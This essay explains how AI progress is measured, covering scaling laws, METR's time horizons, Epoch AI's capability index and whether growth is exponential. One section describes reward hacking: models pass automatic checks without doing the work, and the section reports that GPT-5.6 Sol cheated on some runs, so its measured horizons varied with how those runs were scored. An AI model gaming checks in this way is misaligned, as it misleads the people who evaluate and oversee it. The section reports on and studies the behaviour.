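Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by Ord, uses these numbers to make the pessimistic case that AI has improved quickly over time but poorly per unit of resources. If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would normally call a problem intractable if the resources it needed rose so steeply. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor, and Ord writes that in any other field we would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* he adds that inputs can't keep rising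 exponentially forever, so the steady gains they produce must end too.

Ord also argues that better algorithms divide the compute needed by a constant but don't change the scaling law's exponent. The Transformer is evidence of at least one exception, since its loss fell more steeply with compute than the LSTM's did. A future design might also change the exponent, as Ord acknowledges.

### Small errors and long tasks

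Loss is a technical measure, and people care about what a model can do. On Kaplan's exponent, a 70-fold increase in compute cuts the loss by only about 19 per cent, yet the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was obvious to users. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer an explanation. As in the earlier example of a ten-step job, they assume that every step must succeed. If the model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps H that it can complete with a success rate of s is

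H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.75 per cent, 277 steps. The gains in accuracy get smaller, but each one doubles the length of task the model can complete at that success rate.

The formula is correct, but it answers only part of Ord's argument. To double the length of task it can complete, a model must make half as many mistakes per step. If mistakes fell as slowly as the loss does, ten times the compute would let the model complete tasks only about 12 per cent longer. Sinha and colleagues' argument therefore works only if mistakes fall much faster than the loss.

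Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training methods barely changed with size. The time horizon rose roughly as the 0.45th power of training compute, so ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. That is a much larger proportional change than the 11 per cent cut in loss from the same increase in compute. The horizon still grew less than proportionally with compute, and two families are a small sample. The gains also seemed to level off among the largest models, though less so after the researchers corrected for how well each model balanced size and data.

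To test long tasks directly, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for much longer. Even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

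The models also became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier mistakes, whereas the formula assumes constant accuracy. Making the models larger did not fix this, but training them to reason before answering did. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A new training method can therefore increase the length of tasks models can complete by far more than we would expect from the scaling law for loss.

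### AI research and Moore's law since the 1970s

Douglas and Verstyuk compare AI's output with computing resources over about five decades. They use American investment in computers and the falling price of computation to estimate the total computing power in use, which they find doubled about every two years. To measure output, they count AI papers and patents and use results in chess, language modelling and image recognition. They also construct the Aggregate State of the Art in ML (ASOTA) Index, which works somewhat like a stock market index. It covers 8,858 task-dataset pairs and rises when a model sets a new record or researchers introduce a new benchmark.

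Papers and patents doubled only every ten years, a fifth as often as computing power. Douglas and Verstyuk explain this with a standard economic formula:

Y = A·K^0.2·N^0.8

Y is output, K is computing power, N is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. The exponents come from American research firms, which pay out about 80 per cent of the value they add as wages. Doubling computing power then raises output by only 15 per cent (2^0.2 = 1.15), so output doubles after five doublings of computing power, which take ten years. This assumes a constant number of researchers. If the number grew, output should double sooner.

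The ten-year figure is a poor guide to capability, because papers and patents measure how much researchers publish. The ASOTA Index and other benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, although part of the index's growth comes from new benchmarks rather than better models. Patents have also grown this fast since 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI has been taking a growing share of the world's computing power, though their model holds that share constant. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. They point out that AI's share can't exceed 100 per cent, so its growth can't make up for a slowdown in Moore's law forever.

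They also find it noteworthy that their exponent of 0.2 resembles those of scaling laws, which they put at 0.05 to 0.15. The resemblance is loose, because doubling the output takes five doublings of computing power with an exponent of 0.2 and twenty with 0.05. A scaling law also holds the training method fixed, while the economic formula includes the invention of new methods.

### AI and Moore's law compared

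While Moore's law held in its original form, each generation of chips made components cheaper. AI developers also keep lowering the cost of a given level of performance, but the most capable models have become far more expensive to train. Progress in both fields has depended on growing effort. For chips, this mostly meant more research, while AI has also required much larger budgets for computation.

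| | Moore's law | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Components on a chip | Operations used in training; effective compute is an estimate, and capability has no agreed unit |
| Causes | Smaller components, larger chips, less wasted space, and growing research effort | Larger budgets, better chips, longer runs, and better algorithms and data |
| Pace | Doubling every year at first, later about every two years | Training compute doubles every 5.2 months; algorithmic efficiency grows perhaps tenfold a year (2 to 50) |
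| Cost of staying on trend | Cost per component fell for decades | Cost of the largest training runs rises 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year |
| Return on the input | While Dennard scaling lasted, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power | Ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11 per cent, but may lengthen the tasks a model can do 2.8-fold |
| Limits | Leakage, heat, the thickness of atomic layers, and the limits of printing with light | Money, chip supply, electricity, construction time, and the floor under the loss |

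## How is AI capability measured over time, and what do the curves show?

AI capability has no agreed unit, so researchers infer it from how models perform on tests, and most tests become too easy within a few years.

### Why one benchmark cannot show a long trend

Most benchmark scores cannot rise above 100 per cent. One example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reports that the top score rose from 4.4 per cent to about 72 per cent in the year before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The score doubled four times in that year, but it could not double a fifth time because that would require a score of 144 per cent.

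Percentage scores also give very different growth rates for the same period, depending on the benchmark. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, lists the best scores on three benchmarks around the start of 2025 and later that year. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5 to 25 per cent, a factor of five. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose from about 10 to 25 per cent, a factor of 2.5. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, it rose from about 75 to 85 per cent, a factor of only 1.13. The last factor is the smallest because GPQA Diamond started closest to its ceiling, so it doesn't show that AI improved least at science.

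Harder benchmarks only delay saturation. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) already considered it hard to create a benchmark that would last. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

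Tracking AI capability over many years requires a scale that remains useful after any one test becomes outdated. METR measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human to complete, while Epoch AI uses models tested on more than one benchmark to place the benchmarks on a common scale.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on the tasks it gives to AI. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can score automatically. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts at a task. If three people finish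 a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that about four people typically attempt each task. METR had no valid measurement for 29 per cent of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

These times are for people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster. The task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

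Next, METR runs the AI model on the same tasks, usually six times each. It connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns their results. The score doesn't depend on how long the model takes. A model with a two-hour time horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. If p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, the formula is

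ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a probability of 80 per cent means odds of four to one. The constant α is higher for a stronger model, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task length doubles. This is a logistic curve, but its horizontal axis shows task length, not the date, so its shape is not evidence about whether AI progress will level off. METR fits a separate curve for each model without using the model's release date, so the exponential trend is a finding and not an assumption of the method, as Nguyen and Fithian point out.

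The last step is to read the time horizon off the curve. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 320 minutes and that β is 0.6. At 50 per cent the odds are one to one and their logarithm is zero. At 80 per cent the logarithm is ln 4, or 1.39. To raise it from zero to 1.39, we must halve the task length 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 times, which brings us to about 65 minutes. The same curve gives the other values:

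| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 640 minutes | 35% |
| 320 minutes | 50% |
| 160 minutes | 65% |
| 65 minutes | 80% |
| 11 minutes | 95% |
| 1.6 minutes | 99% |

The slope of 0.6 is only illustrative, and a flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures imply a slope of about 0.4.

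### The series and its doubling time

In about three years, the 50 per cent time horizon of the leading models grew more than 250-fold:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
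| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The precise figures in minutes date from January 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made recent models look somewhat better than they were. The estimate for Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 14.5 hours to 12 hours.

To find the doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against the release date. The answer depends heavily on which models the line includes. These are its estimates from January 2026:

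| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Much of the difference between the last two rows comes from a flat year after GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus came out a year later and had almost the same time horizon. A line that starts in 2023 includes this flat year, while a line that starts in 2024 begins just as the climb resumes. We can check this using only the first and last models of each period. The time horizon doubled every 5.0 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 and every 3.3 months from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5, although the starting values differ by only half a minute.

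Part of the rapid growth after early 2024 may also come from how unevenly the tasks increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, which allows difficulty to rise unevenly with task length. They found that tasks that take a person two minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, so a small improvement was enough for a model to progress from the shorter tasks to the longer ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

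Their curve was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, especially for models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The leading models passed through that range in 2024. If we start instead from o1, which was already past that range, the time horizon doubled every 3.9 months up to Opus 4.5. This estimate is based on two models and three doublings, but it suggests that a doubling time of 89 days is too short to use for forecasts.

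Measured growth also depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The same models' time horizons changed, which METR attributes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while GPT-4's fell from about 5 minutes to 3.5. As a result, the estimated doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 fell from 5.5 months to 5.0.

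In November 2026 METR published a new estimate based on a suite with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. January's estimate was shorter, at 89 days, but it used different tasks and models, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed. The new figure is close to the 3.9-month doubling time between o1 and Opus 4.5.

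One weakness of the new estimate is that it relies on added tasks that are *estimated* to take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update also includes tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse. Before the update, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that difficulty might rise more steeply with task length beyond 30 hours, or hardly at all. In either case, a doubling of the time horizon would no longer represent the same amount of progress as before.

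### Errors in the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results rest on an extremely small and biased sample of people. If the people METR timed were unusually slow, the models look better than they are.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than the time horizons themselves. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every time horizon is too, but the rate of growth stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by adding the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for the hours spent by people who tried a task and failed, which the original method ignores, raises the time horizons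 by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

However, an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler says METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, its recorded times for the hardest tasks are too short, and the true time horizon is growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to settle this.

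### Why the newest models are hardest to measure

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures for estimating its limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

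The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is about 13 months of progress. The measurement is therefore too imprecise to show whether the model is well behind the trend or far ahead of it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, does not take the 12-hour figure literally and adds that human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses.

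Claude Mythos Preview exceeded what the suite could measure. METR added the model to the chart in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes how the result still set off excited talk of an AI takeoff on social media. The chart supports only the weaker conclusion that Mythos was better than its predecessors at long software tasks, by an unknown amount.

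Cheating makes the top of the range harder still to measure. A model may find a way to pass the automatic check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for this, has people review the suspicious ones, and changes scores where necessary. But it is not obvious what the new score should be. Suppose a model honestly completes 40 per cent of its runs on eight-hour tasks, cheats on 20 per cent and fails the rest. We could score the cheating in three ways:

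| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon (slope 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% | 5 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 50% | 8 hours |
| Count it as success | 60% | 13 hours |

In June 2026, METR got three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and did not consider the figures robust. Counting those runs as failures is reasonable for measuring how much useful work the model did. But it may underestimate what the model could have done, since it might also have been able to finish the tasks without cheating.

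### Is 50 per cent too low a bar?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the chart requires only 50 per cent success, when most people would not hire a programmer who fails half the time. He considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI, and the chart does not address it. He also argues that METR's suite was far from exhausted in May 2026, because Mythos would still fail many tasks if the required success rate were 80 or 95 per cent.

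Marcus is right that the level of the curve depends on the success rate required. In the worked example, the same model has a time horizon of more than five hours at 50 per cent success and less than two minutes at 99 per cent. But this does not show that reliability is improving more slowly. If the slope β stays the same from one model to the next, the 80 per cent horizon stays at about a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, and the two double at the same rate. Requiring a higher success rate then only delays the date at which AI reaches a given task length. With a slope of 0.6 and a doubling every 3.6 months, the 80 per cent horizon lags the 50 per cent horizon by about eight months, and the 99 per cent horizon lags it by a little over two years.

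METR's reply relies on this pattern. METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent and expects the same at higher levels. Individual models can depart from the pattern. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 per cent on the original suite, but The Decoder notes that its 80 per cent horizon was about the same as those of older models. Still, Nguyen and Fithian find that curves with one common slope predict held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures, which is decent evidence that the reply holds between 50 and 80 per cent.

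Nobody has good data at 99 per cent reliability, as Marcus points out. METR explains that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2 per cent of the tasks have a faulty check that rejects correct answers, even a perfect model scores only 98 per cent. Any claim that the trend holds at the reliability many businesses need is therefore an extrapolation.

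A model with a 50 per cent success rate also tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian see the same pattern across the models. In 83 per cent of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than we might expect, but someone who learns which tasks a model can do may get much better than 50 per cent reliability from it.

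### How Epoch AI combines many benchmarks

METR's chart covers a narrow range of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more kinds of test and does not involve timing humans. *Frontier Lag* (2026) groups these tests into coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks (those in which a model acts on its own over many steps).

The index uses item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams. The method estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. A candidate who answers questions that most others get wrong is probably strong, and a question that strong candidates get wrong is probably hard. For the ECI, the candidates are AI models and each benchmark plays the part of a question. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

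score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores.

A small example shows how this gets around saturation. Suppose s is 1 for both an old benchmark and a new one. Model A scores 50 per cent on the old benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, and we can set both to 0. Model B scores 88 per cent on the old benchmark, which the formula converts to a capability of 2. It also scores 50 per cent on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2. Model C scores 88 per cent on the new benchmark, so its capability is 2 points higher, or 4. We can compare A with C although they never took the same test. B is the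 only link between them, so an error in either of B's scores would shift C's estimated capability.

Epoch AI sets the zero and the size of a point by fixing the scores of two models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5 gets 150. The best models then score as follows:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
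| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The index rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and by about 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's own trend line for the best models since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year. As with the time horizon, the measured rate depends on the starting date.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, found that capability rose in a straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use dates to calculate capability. The line is straight on an ordinary axis, while METR's trend is straight on a logarithmic axis, so whether the growth counts as exponential depends partly on the scale.

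Mythos, the model that had outgrown METR's suite, had a striking time horizon, but Marcus cites a chart by Naam in which it was not far off the existing trend on the ECI, a broader index. Mythos may have improved more at software than at other things, or its time horizon may have been too noisy to show how far it was from the trend.

This breadth makes an ECI score hard to interpret. A score of 150 shows only how a model compares with others, whereas an eight-hour time horizon describes a kind of task. Epoch AI also estimates all the scores together, so new results can change old scores. For example, it has published both 142.3 and 142.7 for o1. The ECI is also no better than METR's chart at measuring a model that is too capable for the available tests. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, raising the score from 50 to 75 per cent takes about the same gain in capability as raising it from 97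 to 99 per cent. Near the top, a few mislabelled answers can hide an improvement that would be obvious on a harder test.

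## Is the growth exponential, or does that depend on the scale?

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 24 points, while METR's 50 per cent time horizon became 61 times as long. Over time, the leading models' ECI scores have risen almost linearly, while their time horizons have grown exponentially. Both trends can be right, because a quantity that grows linearly on one scale can grow exponentially on another.

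### Five points per doubling

When the ECI launched, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. Naam gives the same figure for the 80 per cent horizons of the models METR has tested. If this rule holds, a model that scores E on the index has a time horizon of

H = H₀·2^((E − E₀)/5)

where H₀ and E₀ are the time horizon and score of some reference model. Whenever E rises by the same number of points each year, H doubles at a regular interval. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. By the five-point rule, those rates correspond to doubling times of 7.5 months and 4 months. METR's own figures are similar: seven months for the long-run trend and 3.6 months in its latest estimate.

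The rule for converting ECI points into doublings of the time horizon is only approximate. Between GPT-4 and o1, the ECI rose 16.5 points while the 50 per cent horizon doubled 3.5 times, or 4.7 points per doubling. Between o1 and GPT-5, the ECI rose only 3.2 points per doubling. The difference matters when people use the rule to estimate unmeasured horizons. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* used it to estimate 80 per cent horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scores 17 points above GPT-5, so its horizon should be about 11 times as long as GPT-5's at five points per doubling, but 19 times as long at four.

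The two scales are related in this way because their formulas are almost the same. If h is a model's 50 per cent horizon and t is the length of a task, we can rewrite METR's formula as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

In the ECI's formula, the score depends on capability minus difficulty. METR's formula has the same form, with log₂ h as capability and log₂ t as difficulty. Epoch AI plots the capability term, while METR plots h, which is 2 raised to the power of its capability term. When Epoch AI analyses METR's data, it first takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes the trend approximately linear. The formulas don't guarantee that either the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon will grow linearly.

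Earlier progress in chess programs was also linear on one scale and exponential on another. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reports that their Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. It concludes that exponential inputs produced only linear progress. But a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the time, which means odds of 1.78 to one, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78. A program whose rating rises linearly therefore has exponentially growing odds of beating any fixed opponent.

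Other measures do not convert into the ECI as neatly. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed comparing models by log-perplexity, which is essentially the loss at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The blogger TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on this measure, despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning, which log-perplexity does not measure.

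More recently, small drops in log-perplexity have accompanied large gains in what models can do. Microsoft's MAI-2 scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that a model at about 0.76, only 7 per cent lower, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. TheZvi cautions that the lower log-perplexity may not have caused the jump in ability, and adds that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact.

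### Scores with a ceiling

Ethan Mollick, a management professor, fitted exponential curves to the scores on four benchmarks. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay written in reply, argues that none of these scores can keep growing exponentially because all four are percentages. On GDPval, which compares AI's work with that of human experts, the fitted curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87 per cent on 5 March. It would have passed 100 per cent around 21 April.

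The objection is correct, but the essay goes further and treats the scores as evidence that improvement follows a logistic curve and is slowing down. That doesn't follow. Suppose a model's capability rises by one point per period, on a benchmark where the ECI's slope is 1:

| Period | Capability minus difficulty | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 0.14 |
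| 2 | −1 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 20 |

The same progress is linear in the second column, logistic in the third and exponential in the fourth. We would therefore expect a score to flatten near 100 per cent even if progress were steady. To show that progress had slowed, we would need evidence that the score flattened sooner than the ceiling alone would explain.

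Odds have no ceiling, so they give a fairer, though imperfect, comparison between benchmarks. During 2025 the best model's odds of a correct answer grew about 6.3-fold on Humanity's Last Exam, 3-fold on FrontierMath and 1.9-fold on GPQA Diamond. Progress on GPQA Diamond no longer looks almost stagnant, as it did when we compared percentages, but the three growth rates still differ.

### Does any scale measure capability itself?

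Gregory Lewis, a critic of METR's chart cited by Nguyen and Fithian, argues that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. If he is right, we can say that one model is better than another but not how much better, so we can't yet say whether capability grows exponentially.

Lewis's argument starts from the gap between what a test measures and what people want to know. A mathematics test counts correct answers, but people want to know how skilled someone is at mathematics. A loose relationship between the two is enough to rank people, but comparing the size of two gains requires a much closer one. Running speed helps a footballer, for example, but a player who runs 10 per cent faster is not 10 per cent better at football.

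Raw benchmark scores are clearly not proportional to capability. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who gets four. The value of an extra point also depends on the job. An autopilot is useless until it is almost perfect, whereas a system that made a scientific breakthrough on one attempt in a hundred would be extremely valuable.

The ECI looks more promising, because Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that this equality comes from the formula. Epoch AI assumes a logistic curve, so on a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of capability and going from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. Other curves can fit the scores just as well.

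Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since a different curve would give much the same overall picture. He is more worried by the assumption that the curves for all benchmarks differ only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the data show only how the models rank. A chart of rank alone would be a bad measure of progress, because a company could push the line up a hundred places by releasing a hundred tiny upgrades.

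Lewis argues that treating time horizons as a measure of capability leads to absurd conclusions. He uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

That is a weaker objection than it sounds, because it is true of anything that more than doubles. When the number of transistors on a chip doubles, the new chip adds as many transistors as all earlier progress combined, and nobody finds this absurd. The example is a good reason not to equate task length with capability, but it is not evidence against exponential growth in task length.

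Lewis also suggests that the exponential might arise because the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. A doctoral student in mathematics might solve an exam problem in an hour that would take an educated outsider weeks with a textbook, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times more capable. If so, AI ability could be rising linearly while the time horizon grows exponentially. Lewis accepts that the numbers fit either reading.

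### What human time adds

The best reply to Lewis is that hours of human work matter however we define capability. Employers pay for those hours and managers use them to plan, and neither can do that with points on the ECI.

Nguyen and Fithian call this approach capability anchoring. Researchers estimate each task's difficulty for AI and each model's ability, find how difficulty relates to some external quantity, and then express ability in units of that quantity. The Lexile Framework does something similar for reading.

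An anchor of this kind is useful only if it predicts which tasks will be hard for AI. Human time predicts this well on METR's software tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found human time a poor predictor across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. METR's November update includes an example from AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. We therefore can't use a time horizon measured on software tasks to infer how long a task AI can handle in general.

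### Is every doubling the same step?

Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks adds an hour of work, while going from one work week to two adds about 40 hours. METR's chart shows each increase as one doubling. In the simple model where every step of a task must succeed, doubling the length of task an AI can handle always requires halving its error rate per step, which is a reason to treat the two increases as equal.

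In real projects, someone who can manage one week of work already knows how to keep notes, check their work and recover from mistakes, and may need few new skills for the second week. An AI with those skills might find two weeks barely harder than one, so a small improvement could lengthen its time horizon enormously. But long projects may also depend on ideas that extra time doesn't supply. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915, and it's not clear that any amount of time would have been enough.

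METR's older suite can't settle the question for tasks that take people weeks, because its longest tasks take about 30 hours. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian ran a test on shorter tasks, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their baseline was METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder by the same amount, and they compared it with two alternatives.

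Model 1 replaces the straight line with a flexible curve f that can only rise and is the same for every AI:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Doubling the length of a task makes it much harder for AI in ranges where f is steep, but hardly any harder where f is flat.

Model 2 uses the same kind of curve but gives each task its own difficulty, since two one-hour tasks may not be equally hard. It also allows related tasks to be unusually hard or easy as a group. Repeated runs of one AI on one task tend to end the same way, so the model treats six runs as less information than six independent results.

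Nguyen and Fithian tested which version best predicts success by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They fitted each version to four groups and tested its predictions on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been the test group. Models 1 and 2 beat the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy, though for most individual AI models the difference was within the margin of error.

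In both alternatives, f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The alternatives substantially change the time horizons of six AI models in that range, moving some outside METR's 95 per cent confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, all three versions give nearly the same time horizons. The long exponential rise remains, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it, but the doublings in the flat range were smaller steps than the others.

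Model 2 assigns each AI an ability, α, that is not converted into minutes. Their most surprising result is that these abilities, once rescaled to fit METR's chart, matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Model 2's own time horizons were a visibly worse match. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a chart of ability, relabelled in minutes, than to a chart of the task lengths AI can handle.

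This supports Lewis's suspicion that converting to human time produces the exponential shape. But the conversion is not arbitrary, because difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range.

### What does not depend on the scale

Stretching the axis of a single measure doesn't change the order of the models, but different measures can rank them differently. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field.

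The date when AI first managed a particular task also does not depend on a scale. METR estimates that the leading models took 21 months to go from an even chance of completing 3.5-minute tasks to the same chance on 40-minute tasks, then 8 more months to reach 3.6 hours and another 6 to reach 12 hours. Whether that counts as speeding up depends on how far apart we think these milestones are, which again depends on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian avoid this problem by charting how the chance of success at several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, changed from one AI to the next.

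Changing the scale can remove a gradual change in speed, just as a logarithmic axis turns an exponential into a straight line. But a sudden change remains under any smooth rescaling. If capability A suddenly starts to grow twice as fast, so does the rescaled capability g(A), because its speed is g′(A)·dA/dt and g′(A) is the same just before and just after the change.

Epoch AI finds that growth sped up in 2024 on both measures, by 90 per cent in April on the ECI and by 40 per cent in October on the time horizon. If each doubling of the time horizon always corresponded to five ECI points, both measures should have sped up by the same percentage at the same time. Either the number of ECI points per doubling changed, or the data are too noisy to measure the acceleration well.

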